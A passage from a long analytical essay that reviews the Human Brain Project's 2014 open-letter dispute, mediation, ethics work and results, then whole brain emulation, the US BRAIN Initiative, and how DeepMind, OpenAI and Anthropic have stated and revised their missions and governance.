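The letter had 154 signatures on the first morning, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014), and more than 500 three days later, according to Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014). By September it had over 750. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* quotes one of the letter's organisers, Zach Mainen of the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme in Portugal, who objected that, contrary to how its backers had promoted it, the project was a narrow computing effort without "a realistic plan for understanding brain function".

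The project's money came from a Commission programme for future and emerging technologies, so its defenders could argue that an emphasis on computing was no surprise. The signatories also had an interest in the outcome, because many of them could have applied for the individual grants they recommended. But Mainen had some reason to criticise how backers had promoted the project, since few members of the public would have guessed that the Human Brain Project was mainly a computing programme.

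The project's leaders replied that they were "saddened" by a letter that divided the field, and they invited the signatories to discuss their concerns, as New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter* reported. The Commission answered on 18 July that it was confident of meeting the objections, according to European Sources Online's *EC 'confident' in human brain project* (2014). In September the project's board of directors formally began mediation.

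### Why the critics had leverage

The signatories could withhold things the project needed, though none of them could cut off its funding. The core project was due to receive about €50 million a year from the Commission, and the partnering projects another €50 million, largely from national funding bodies. If neuroscientists refused to apply, much of the second sum would have no recipients. Two neuroscientists warned in a comment, excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *European brain initiative mired in too much IT* (2014), that a boycott could also leave the project's planned databases empty. The project was unusually vulnerable to a boycott because its simulation depended on other people's measurements.

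The timing also helped, because the Commission was about to review the project before deciding on the next round of funding and could ask for changes without breaking a commitment. The experts who had doubted Strategic Computing in 1984 had neither advantage.

The mediation committee had 27 members, from inside and outside the project. Wolfgang Marquardt, who led it, was also head of the Jülich research centre in Germany, one of the project's partners, so it was not a fully independent tribunal. It reported in March 2015. Its scientific recommendations, and what Pipa and colleagues say happened afterwards, were as follows:

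| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| Set concrete long-term objectives that the project could achieve in time | Fewer and clearer scientific goals |
| Concentrate on fewer activities | Three scientific areas in the last phase, from 2020 |
| Build complementary models at several scales | Software that linked detailed networks to models of the whole brain |
| Bring back cognitive and systems neuroscience | Four new topics, though some of the work stayed disconnected from the rest |
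| Reserve money for groups outside the project | Open calls, which also brought in small companies |
| Describe the mission "clearly and faithfully" | A new communication strategy, though opinion in the field remained partly polarised |

In early 2015 the board dissolved the executive committee through which Markram and two colleagues had run the project. Katrin Amunts, who maps the human brain at Jülich, became scientific director in 2016. Markram kept running Blue Brain, which continued with Swiss funding until the end of 2024.

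The project's stated goal changed less abruptly than this history suggests, because its original grant proposal had promised both to build computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". After the mediation, the project concentrated on the infrastructure and no longer presented a simulated human brain as its goal. It later named the infrastructure EBRAINS, a collection of brain maps, data, modelling software and computing services for researchers. A famous capability goal had given way to a service for a particular group of users. This is closer to a use goal, although the users were scientists rather than patients.

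The letter was probably not the only cause of these changes. The Commission's own first review also required closer links between the neuroscience and the computing platforms, and might have led to some of the changes anyway. Pipa and colleagues found that one of them, the abrupt replacement of the cognitive research groups in 2016, made that work less coherent for a time, although the open call attracted very good proposals.

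### An ethics programme inside the project

Neuroscientists and philosophers began planning the project's ethics work in Paris in 2011, two years before the project started. They based it on *responsible research and innovation*, in which researchers and the people their work may affect consider its possible consequences while it is under way, and the researchers adjust the work in response. The project followed a version that EPSRC, the British funder behind the SPICE stage gate, also promotes. Its four parts are anticipation, reflection, engagement and action.

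About 5% of the project's budget went to the social sciences and humanities, the same share that Congress had required for the genome project's ethics programme. Philosophers used a quarter of this money, partly to examine what scientists mean by "simulation" and "consciousness". Kathinka Evers, one of the first two leaders of the social sciences and humanities programme, co-wrote a 2014 article called "To Simulate or not to Simulate". The ethicists could therefore publish questions about the project's purpose, but it was not their job to decide them.

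The Foresight Lab, a group of social scientists at King's College London, worked from 2013 to 2020 to anticipate the effects of the research. They interviewed scientists and others with a stake in it, scanned for new developments, and wrote short near-future science fiction stories to start discussions at workshops. They learned, for example, that people were broadly willing to let medical researchers use their health data, but less willing if private owners would take the benefits.

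The Lab can also claim the clearest documented effect on the project's science. Many brain modellers elsewhere distrusted the project and suspected it wanted to impose its own kind of model on everyone. In June 2015 the Lab brought some of them together with the project's modellers for three days in the Swiss village of Hermance. By the Lab's account in Bitsch, the meeting started the conversation that led The Virtual Brain, a separate modelling effort, to join the project and become a key part of it. The Lab's members call this effect unexpected. They had helped change what the project built by getting rival scientists to talk, without anyone having to uphold an ethical objection.

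*The ethics rapporteurs.* The last phase had more than 100 tasks, too many for a central office to follow, so scientists in each part of the project volunteered as rapporteurs. They reported ethical issues to the ethics staff and wrote a one-page summary of each. Once a year, rapporteurs, managers and ethics staff met to discuss each part of the project. The Commission's reviewers found early attempts at managing ethics unsatisfactory and gave the highest rating for the first time in May 2022. That rating mostly shows that the project could document its compliance with rules on patients, animals and personal data.

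The ethics work changed some administrative practices here too. After the ethicists and their outside advisers published a joint opinion on privacy, the project set up a working group on data governance and created the post of data protection officer.

The independent Ethics Advisory Board began in 2014 as two committees with 15 members in total. Neither had a clear mandate, and they spent their first months working out their role. One covered research ethics, which local committees already handled, so the two merged in 2015 into a board of nine unpaid members. The board helped set up a register of concerns and the post of ombudsperson.

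*Dual use* usually means civil research that also has military applications. European Union rules limited the project to civil applications, but its ethicists thought the distinction between civil and military too simple, because a police force or a political party might also misuse brain research. In 2018 they proposed that researchers should consider political, security, intelligence and military uses together. A working group, made up mostly of rapporteurs, then met every two months to discuss such concerns and ran training sessions. Inga Ulnicane's account of the group in Bitsch's collection describes new habits of discussion, but names no research that the group stopped or redesigned. Discussion also could not control how people would later use the open platform the project was building, because a rule about what the project's own staff work on does not bind those users.

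### What the ethicists could not question

Three former members of the advisory board, Berit Bringedal, Markus Christen and Josep Domingo-Ferrer, wrote that they had no overall view of the personal data the project's teams were collecting, and ended up considering only the larger issues that coordinators and team leaders sent them. They had also identified two dangers in the project, "optimism bias" and the risk that it had become "too big to fail", but found no effective way to deal with either. They suspected that scientists who oversell a project to win money may oversell its ethics work too.

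These two dangers were close to what the neuroscientists complained about in 2014. Advisers need some way to make a project's leaders listen when it has promised too much, and these advisers had none.

The Foresight Lab reached a similar conclusion. Its members had made some researchers more aware of social issues, but wrote that foresight still needed a way to influence "the priorities and direction of research". Many scientists saw their work as basic research, too far from any application for them to be responsible for its uses. Some of the main lines of work, including Blue Brain itself, were already years old when the ethicists arrived, which made it hard to follow Collingridge's advice to intervene early.

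Members of the public did raise a question about the project's purpose when consulted. Between autumn 2021 and summer 2022, the ethics team consulted more than 450 citizens and 25 experts in six countries about the use of brain data. The citizens asked for better consent forms and an independent board to oversee data. They also wanted more research on preventing brain disease, and funds spread more widely to include neglected disorders. Their advice would have been more useful in 2012, when the Commission was still deciding what to fund.

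René von Schomberg, a philosopher who helped develop responsible research and innovation, thought the project had made its research more responsible, but not the products that might come out of it. Its office for commercial partnerships seemed to support anything that might sell. He feared that companies would use the data to develop brain-stimulation devices and keep secret the software that regulators would need to inspect.

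### What €607 million of EU funding produced

The Commission asked five outside experts to assess the project in 2024. All of them had taken part in its earlier reviews, so they were partly judging the results of decisions they had helped to shape. Their tone is very favourable, which makes their criticisms more telling.

Over ten years the Human Brain Project received €607 million from the European Union and involved more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions in 19 countries. They produced over 3,000 publications, founded 12 companies and filed 92 patents, 12 of which had been granted. By September 2023, EBRAINS offered about 160 tools and had 8,475 users at around 1,500 institutions. Pipa and colleagues caution that such user figures may include people who logged in only once. The European Commission gave EBRAINS another €38 million to continue until 2026.

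The panel particularly admired the project's three-dimensional atlas of the human brain, which contains over 200 maps. It also praised the project's work on neuromorphic computers, whose chips imitate networks of neurons and use little power. Two such machines already existed, and the project paid for the software that let other researchers use them.

The medical result closest to Markram's third reason was a method for planning epilepsy surgery with The Virtual Brain. Doctors scan a patient's brain to see how its regions connect. Researchers then model each region with an equation that can simulate a seizure, and adjust the model until it matches recordings of the patient's seizures. The adjusted model indicates where the seizures start, which helps surgeons decide what to remove. A clinical trial at 13 French hospitals, with an expected 356 patients, was testing whether the method improves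 the outcome of surgery. The panel was still waiting for the trial's results in July 2024.

This work supports the use of simulation in medicine, but not the cell-by-cell simulation of a whole human brain that had made the project famous. The panel reports no such simulation. The Virtual Brain, which came from outside the original project, represents the average activity of large groups of neurons and does not need a model of every cell.

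The panel's main scientific criticism was that the project had given too little support to explaining human behaviour, especially in the early years, and that its early findings about cognition rarely went beyond what others already knew. Work on brain-inspired AI was "quite fragmented", and by the end the project had produced few robotic applications. Doctors and researchers made little use of the project's platform for sharing hospital data, which had been one of its first priorities. Only eight of the 155 partners were small or medium-sized companies. The panel also acknowledged that scientists still do not fully understand the human brain, though it would be unfair to blame one project for that.

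### The project and the four checks

Markram's reasons for simulating a brain included a fairly specific one about mental illness and a vague one, "getting along with each other." The later aim of providing shared tools for brain researchers was also specific, but much more modest.

On the second check, the original promise had a deadline and could fail. Markram's ten years ended in 2019 without a simulated human brain, but the project had changed its aim by then and nobody had to report a failure. The project later used 15 performance indicators and exceeded its targets on nine. Several of these counted the institutions that used EBRAINS or contributed to it, and it could have met those targets without helping any patients. The epilepsy trial is a better test because it can show that the model doesn't help.

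The Commission had picked the project from six finalists, but this was not a comparison between ways of understanding the brain. The other winner, for example, was a programme on graphene, a form of carbon. The open letter proposed an alternative within brain research, which was to spend the same money on many smaller grants. The Commission did not adopt this alternative, but the mediators recommended reserving part of the budget for groups outside the project.

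The Commission could refuse to renew the project, and it used that power to get changes without ending it. The neuroscientists had no official role, but they could refuse to take part, and the project could not easily replace them. The ethicists had neither kind of power, because the project paid their salaries and could have gone on collecting data and building models if they had resigned.

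## Whole brain emulation and other brain programmes, 2008–2026

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain into software closely enough that the software behaves as that brain would. This is more ambitious than simulating a typical human brain, a goal the Human Brain Project gave up. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimated in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on emulation directly. The field is therefore not yet an AI megaproject, although copying a human brain would certainly take one. The US government launched its much larger BRAIN Initiative in 2013 for a different purpose, to give scientists better tools for studying brains.

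### How to copy a brain

The best-known plan for emulation is a roadmap that two Oxford researchers wrote after a workshop in 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, treated a brain as a system with an internal state x. One rule, f, turns that state and the input I from the senses into the next state. Another rule, g, turns the state into an output O, such as speech or movement:

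```
x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))
O(t) = g(x(t))
```

A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation must also follow the same rule, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

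Researchers would first scan the brain by preserving it chemically after death, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photographing each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and the workshop's participants thought each image would have to show details of about 5 nanometres.

Software then lines up the images and traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a *connectome*, a diagram of which neurons connect to which.

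Finally, researchers fit a working model to the diagram. The diagram doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another, so they also need recordings from the living brain. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, which fires when its total input reaches 1. In the recordings, A and B always fire together, and C fires just after them. The connections from A and B might have strengths of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5, and all three models match the recordings perfectly. To choose between them, researchers have to make A and B fire separately, which they can do in small animals by using light to switch on particular neurons. They also have to record an animal's brain before slicing it, and Zanichelli and colleagues found that datasets with both activity and wiring from the same animal are exceptionally rare.

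Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis was that people could copy a brain without understanding the whole of it, if they had a complete list of its parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours. This works for computers, because an engineer can copy what a program does without modelling the electric currents in the chip. It will work for brains only if they also have a level below which the details can be ignored. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that this level lies between the firing of neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still listed this as a central unresolved question.

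### From worm to mouse

Researchers have made the most progress with very small brains. The figures below come mainly from Zanichelli and colleagues and from *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, which the Allen Institute in Seattle published in May 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | All of it, about ten times | About half of the neurons |
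| Larval zebrafish | Under 1 million | Whole brain scanned, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | The whole brain, in both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Tiny areas, in hospital patients |

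The largest complete map covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Google and the Janelia research campus published it in September 2026 (Google Research, *A connectomics milestone*). It contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

Brain mapping has become much cheaper. The first worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, and recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. Even at $100, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a roughly similar 2023 estimate for the mouse by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, of $200–300 million for the images and $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. Newer software has cut the cost of checking to about that of taking the images, so both estimates may already be too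 high.

Recording a brain's activity is harder than mapping its structure, because researchers can spend years mapping a dead brain but can't spend that long recording a living one. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. For mice and people, researchers would have to infer what each neuron does from its shape, connections and chemistry, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

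Some organisations are less patient. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, describes its mission as "emulating human-scale intelligence". In March 2026 it announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly and released a video of the fly's simulated brain controlling a simulated body. It made a more modest claim in its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which described the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress".

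Two weeks later Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, demonstrated that the movement in such a video doesn't by itself show that a model has captured the fly's brain. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that Brunton's team connected a simulation of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body, trained the combination, and found that the worm's wiring could control the fly's body too.

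Eon nonetheless plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The mouse schedule is hard to believe. Current mapping projects aim to cover 2–3% of a mouse's brain, and Eon's seed round, $3.5 million according to its investor Untapped Ventures, would pay for a tiny part of the work. The Allen Institute's article gives three to eight years for a complete fly or zebrafish and "a few decades" for a human. Carboncopies, which promotes emulation, acknowledges that there is "no validated working model of any brain" and is organising a competition to test methods of building one.

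In 2026, Stanford University began a related project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on data that its researchers will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, a model trained to match recordings could be only a simulation.

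### Reasons to emulate a brain

The most practical reason is research. A digital brain could let scientists run experiments that would be too expensive with real tissue, and test drugs for conditions such as Alzheimer's disease and addiction. Blue Brain's critics objected that a detailed model explains nothing by itself, and that objection applies here too. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that researchers could copy a brain first and then learn how it works by experimenting on the copy.

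*8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* doubts that anyone will make a working copy of a brain without first understanding how its parts work, and prefers to ask, for example, how a particular receptor helps a mouse survive. Work on the worm *C. elegans* gives this doubt some support. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, repeats the critics' complaint that scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm. But researchers have recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once, so nobody has yet tried the method with complete data.

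Some people hope to survive as emulations. Sandberg and Bostrom listed "digital immortality" and back-up copies among the possible benefits, if concerns about personal identity could be resolved. These concerns are serious because the scan requires a dead brain. If two computers then ran the same emulation, both copies would remember being the person, but at most one could be that person. Asking the copies could not settle the matter, because a perfect copy would sincerely report that it had survived whether or not it had.

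Sandberg and Bostrom also thought that the economic impact of copyable brains could be "immense", but they did not show that the people whose brains were copied would benefit. For example, an employer with 1,000 copies of a skilled engineer might no longer need the original engineer.

Supporters who worry about AI see emulation as a safer route to machine intelligence because a machine built like a human brain might share human values, or at least be easier to align with them than one designed from scratch. Eon Systems makes a similar promise in the title *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*.

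*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that "the safety case is weak". Emulations would not obviously be more trustworthy than other AI, and researchers can learn about human values more cheaply from living people. Emulations would also cost tens to hundreds of times more than people for the same mental work, and far more than ordinary AI systems. On this analysis, emulation would be worth funding mainly if governments had agreed to stop other AI development long enough for emulation to mature. This is a strong objection, because a safer way to build advanced AI is of little use if someone else builds it decades earlier by another method. It does not rule out a smaller benefit, such as learning from brains how to make AI easier to control.

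The same lessons could also make AI more powerful. Sandberg and Bostrom counted AI based on partial results as a benefit of emulation research, and the Allen Institute likewise mentions more accurate and efficient AI in its article. This is a reason for anyone who supports emulation as the safer route to worry. Companies could copy a brain's method of learning from a few examples long before anyone copies a person's values, and the research would then speed up the development of the machines it was meant to pre-empt. So far there is little sign of this, because researchers still can't reliably infer what a circuit does from its wiring, but the risk will grow as they learn to do so.

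### Could an emulation suffer?

Sandberg and Bostrom's highest levels of success include a "mind emulation", which would be conscious in the way a normal human is. They did not examine how to reach it, and the workshop had left ethics for later. But their method makes the ethical questions more pressing, because if engineers can copy a brain without learning how it produces consciousness, they can also unknowingly create something that feels pain.

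Philosophers have approached this problem through the ethics of animal research. If pain is what matters, how an emulation may be treated depends on whether it feels any. Immanuel Kant thought that animals did not matter in themselves, but that a person who kicks a dog is still cruel. On his view, it might be wrong to torment an emulated dog even if it felt nothing.

In a comment on the Asimov Press site, a reader of Schons's article suggested that a human emulation faithful enough to be useful in experiments deserves the same protection as a person. Schons replied that he shared this intuition. This undermines part of the medical case for emulation. A model for testing antidepressants has to reproduce depression, and if it also feels depressed, researchers may need its consent, which would remove much of the advantage of using a model instead of human volunteers.

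No emulation project appears to have published a rule about suffering. Zanichelli and colleagues left ethics and consciousness out of their report, which they describe as mainly technical. The Allen Institute's article says scientists must consider the ethics of emulating a brain, but sets no conditions. A stage gate would suit this research well, because researchers expect to finish emulating a fly long before they can attempt a mouse. They could agree in advance on what they must know about pain before moving on.

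### The BRAIN Initiative and its ethicists

President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative in April 2013. In a passage quoted in *Integrating Ethics into Science Education and Research* (Riley and Emery, 2015), he promised scientists the tools to get "a dynamic picture of the brain in action" and better understand how people think, learn and remember, goals that do not require building a brain.

Obama also asked his bioethics commission to propose ethical standards for neuroscience, and it responded with a two-volume report, *Gray Matters*. According to the Society for Neuroscience's *Presidential Commission Releases Study of Bioethical Issues Related to BRAIN Initiative* (2014), the first volume recommended that researchers and funders "integrate ethics early and explicitly throughout research" and evaluate different ways of doing so. The second covered three controversies: drugs and devices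 that enhance the mind, consent by people with impaired judgement, and the use of neuroscience in court. Anderson introduced it for the commission in *Bioethics Commission Releases Final Neuroscience Report as Part of BRAIN Initiative* (2015). The commission could only advise, so neither volume bound laboratories or funders.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which leads the BRAIN Initiative, set up a neuroethics working group in 2015. The initiative lists the group's first priorities as research with invasive devices, changes to a person's sense of self, privacy and discrimination, and commercial uses. These are mostly safety questions, and some have immediate consequences for patients. For example, the group's 2022 workshop on brain implants covered who should look after people after a trial ends.

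The group may examine selected grant applications and offer researchers an ethics consultation "when appropriate". NIH BRAIN Initiative's *What is Neuroethics?* lists the group's other tasks as identifying and anticipating problems, providing input and publishing guidance. None of these tasks gives it the power to refuse a project, and the NIH decides whether to fund one that worries the group. The group was still meeting in January 2026 and has lasted longer than the genome project's ethics advisers, who stopped work after seven or eight years.

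The group may soon have to deal with emulation, even though the initiative doesn't aim for it. The initiative's BRAIN CONNECTS programme is meant to produce a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain and a less detailed one of a human brain, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. A programme that only makes tools can thus fund much of someone else's capability goal. In 2025 the group held workshops on digital twins and on large AI models trained on brain data, but the workshops focused on data sharing.

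### Emulation, the BRAIN Initiative and the four checks

Supporters of emulation have given one specific reason for it, to test treatments. Eon's hope that humans will "flourish" is much vaguer. The BRAIN Initiative was more specific about its tools than about what people would gain from them, but it has since produced some results that patients could judge. *From Discovery to Hope* (Montojo, 2026) describes a small pilot study of implants that detected brain activity linked to fear in people with severe post-traumatic stress disorder and responded by stimulating the brain. A larger trial could show that such implants don't work.

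Sandberg and Bostrom did unusually well on the second check when it came to the technology. They listed the assumptions that emulation depends on, called for experiments to test them, and explained which discovery would show that emulation was impossible. The purposes of emulation are harder to test, because researchers could find out whether an emulation predicts a drug's effects, but not whether a person has survived as an emulation.

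The comparison of emulation with ordinary AI and human workers came from a critic and was unfavourable to emulation. Nobody in the field seems to have compared the medical benefits of an emulated brain with those of spending the same money on better clinical trials.

Congress can refuse to fund the BRAIN Initiative, but recent budget changes are little evidence of whether it has reviewed the programme's purpose. Funding fell from $680 million in 2023 to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* attributes the 2025 cut to a funding schedule that Congress had fixed years earlier. The budget rose to $429 million for 2026, according to SfN's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). The scheduled money runs out after that year, and The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly 500 million to sustain BRAIN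 Initiative* reports that 150 organisations have asked Congress to replace it. When Congress considers that request, it could ask what the programme's tools have done for patients.

Eon needs no such approval as long as its investors are willing to pay. But the next stage of emulation will need much richer backers. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that emulating a brain of under a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Those backers could insist on a rule about suffering before anyone starts emulating a mouse brain.

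## How the AGI labs stated their missions, 2010–2026

Since 2010, private companies rather than governments have led the pursuit of AGI. Several of their founders feared AGI, so they raised safety questions in their first public statements, and some wrote limits on their own conduct into contracts and company charters. They gave less attention to whether anyone should build AGI at all. Most justified building it by citing its expected benefits or arguing that someone else would probably build it anyway.

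### DeepMind and Google's ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Their stated plan was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. The first half is a capability goal, and the second is too broad to identify any particular use. In a 2011 interview, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. The company, now Google DeepMind, has since described its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity, which adds a safety commitment and a beneficiary but still doesn't specify a use.

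In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Google DeepMind researchers proposed defining AGI by level of performance. A "competent" AGI would do at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of mental tasks, while a superintelligence would outperform everyone.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it published neither the members' names nor their powers. Hal Hodson reported in *1843* magazine in 2019 that the founders had obtained a signed agreement giving the board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. If so, the board could, on paper, have kept the finished machine from the company that had paid for it. But the agreement would have taken effect only once AGI existed, and Collingridge thought control was hardest at that late stage.

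### OpenAI's founding and its Charter

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges and the goal of advancing "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity. Its founders thought AI might eventually match people at virtually every intellectual task. They found it equally hard to imagine how much this could benefit society and how much damage it could do if people built or used it incorrectly. They wrote that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading laboratory that could put "a good outcome for all" ahead of its own interests.

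This is a reason to have a certain kind of builder, assuming that someone will build the machine. Sam Altman, one of the founders, had at least considered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. In May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. The email, which became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, is a clear example of the race argument, though Altman's rival was a company rather than a country.

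In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition uses the labour market as its benchmark but doesn't specify how to measure "most". Suppose machines outperform people in jobs that employ 60% of workers but pay only 40% of all wages. These machines would qualify as AGI if "most" refers to the number of jobs, but not if it refers to their value in wages.

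The Charter also argues briefly for building. OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to deal with AGI's effects on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It gave no evidence for this. It acknowledged that it could fulfil its mission without building AGI itself, by helping others build AGI that benefits everyone.

In its Charter, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The parties would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

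OpenAI promised to stop competing with a rival project and help it if the rival was close to building AGI and careful about safety, but OpenAI would have to judge for itself whether a rival met those conditions. The promise has a large gap because it wouldn't apply if the leading project were reckless, so OpenAI would be free to race against the rival it had most reason to fear. The promise also could not prevent AGI, since the rival would still build it, with OpenAI's help.

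### The profit cap and the non-profit board

By 2019 OpenAI had decided that it needed billions of dollars for computing power, so it created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times their stake, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Anything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI expected lower caps for later investors.

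OpenAI's non-profit board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost their entire stake. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, the company's operating agreement defined the mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity".

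On paper, this gave the board very broad power. It could have stopped a model or given up a profitable product without having to justify the decision to investors. But three of its eight members, including Altman, worked for the company they were meant to control.

OpenAI's 2019 announcement also lists three dangers. Two are familiar safety questions: machines pursuing goals their operators specified badly, and criminals taking over a system. The third is an "out-of-control economy that grows without resulting in improvements to human lives". Here OpenAI came close to asking what AGI was for, because the machines could work exactly as designed and leave nobody better off. It didn't propose a way to detect or prevent this.

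### Where "safely" went

OpenAI's founding announcement exists in two versions. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) copied it on the day of publication for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from advanced technology. That copy says OpenAI wants AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words from OpenAI's website. OpenAI's page still carries the original date, but it now reads "as possible", without "safely", and doesn't note a change. The missing word had limited how widely OpenAI would share AI, not whether to build it.

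A better-known deletion was in the tax returns that OpenAI, like other American charities, must file. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the mission text from each return and notes that the tax authority can use it to judge whether a charity should keep its tax exemption.

| Tax year | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | First version: help the world "build safe AI technology", free of any need for financial return |
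| 2018 | Dropped the wish to share its plans and capabilities openly |
| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" from "benefit humanity as a whole" |
| 2021 | Undertook to build "general-purpose artificial intelligence" itself, and to deploy it responsibly |
| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Cut everything except one sentence, that its mission is to ensure AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

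The word "safely" appeared only in OpenAI's tax filings for 2022 and 2023, although every version of the mission up to then had mentioned "safe" AI. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 has both words. Fortune (2026) incorrectly reported that "safely" had appeared in every filing before the last one.

Ebrahim, in *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, was among the first to notice the 2024 deletion, and interprets it as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety. The remaining sentence is weak evidence for this, because OpenAI had used almost the same words in the Charter before it had any investors, although there it immediately went on to promise "safe and beneficial AGI". The loss of the phrase about financial return is stronger evidence. OpenAI filed the new text in late 2025, around the time it adopted a structure that lets investors own ordinary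 shares.

OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the non-profit became a foundation with 26% of a new public benefit corporation. Such a company must consider the public good as well as its shareholders. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Ebrahim's claim that the foundation's board has given up nearly three-quarters of its control confuses owning shares with choosing directors. Ebrahim's worry that the foundation's directors would be supervising themselves is better founded, because all but one of them also sat on the company's board.

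The restructuring removed the profit cap, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware imposed conditions in return. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that directors must consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security, and that a committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model. The company also had to adopt the Charter as its principles, so the promise to stop competing formally remains.

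### OpenAI's goals in 2026

Altman (2026) left that promise out of the five new principles in *Our principles*. He wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This covers more situations than the Charter's clause because it doesn't depend on a rival being ahead, but it specifies no trigger and commits OpenAI to less. Altman's first principle is to resist the concentration of power, and he wants important decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes, not left to the labs.

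Six weeks later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* that the point of AI is what people can do with it, such as understanding a medical bill, starting a small business or caring for an ageing parent. They did not want to automate everything, which they thought would be unfulfilling as well as dangerous. They wrote that a key long-term job for people would be "deciding what is worth doing".

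Altman and Pachocki then listed OpenAI's three main goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth with widely shared gains, and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. The first is a capability goal with a date, because they thought AI systems might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. The third would give everyone an AGI and leave them to find a use for it. Japan's planners had also mentioned care of the elderly before describing a reasoning computer. Altman and Pachocki's examples, such as help with medical bills, have as little visible connection with what OpenAI chose to build, since someone who mainly wanted to help with medical bills might have worked on that problem directly.

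Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could coordinate leading AI projects and slow development when necessary.

### Anthropic's reasons for building what it fears

Some of Anthropic's founders had led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model, at OpenAI. In the 2021 launch announcement, the founders described a company that would "combine safety research with scaling ML models" (quoted in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum). Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest explanation of why scaling should accompany safety research.

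Anthropic's argument starts from a forecast that AI might equal or exceed people at most intellectual tasks within about a decade. The company based this on the computing power used to train the largest models, which had been growing tenfold a year and had reliably made models better as it grew. Anthropic would have preferred the change to take centuries, but thought it had to plan for the faster one it expected.

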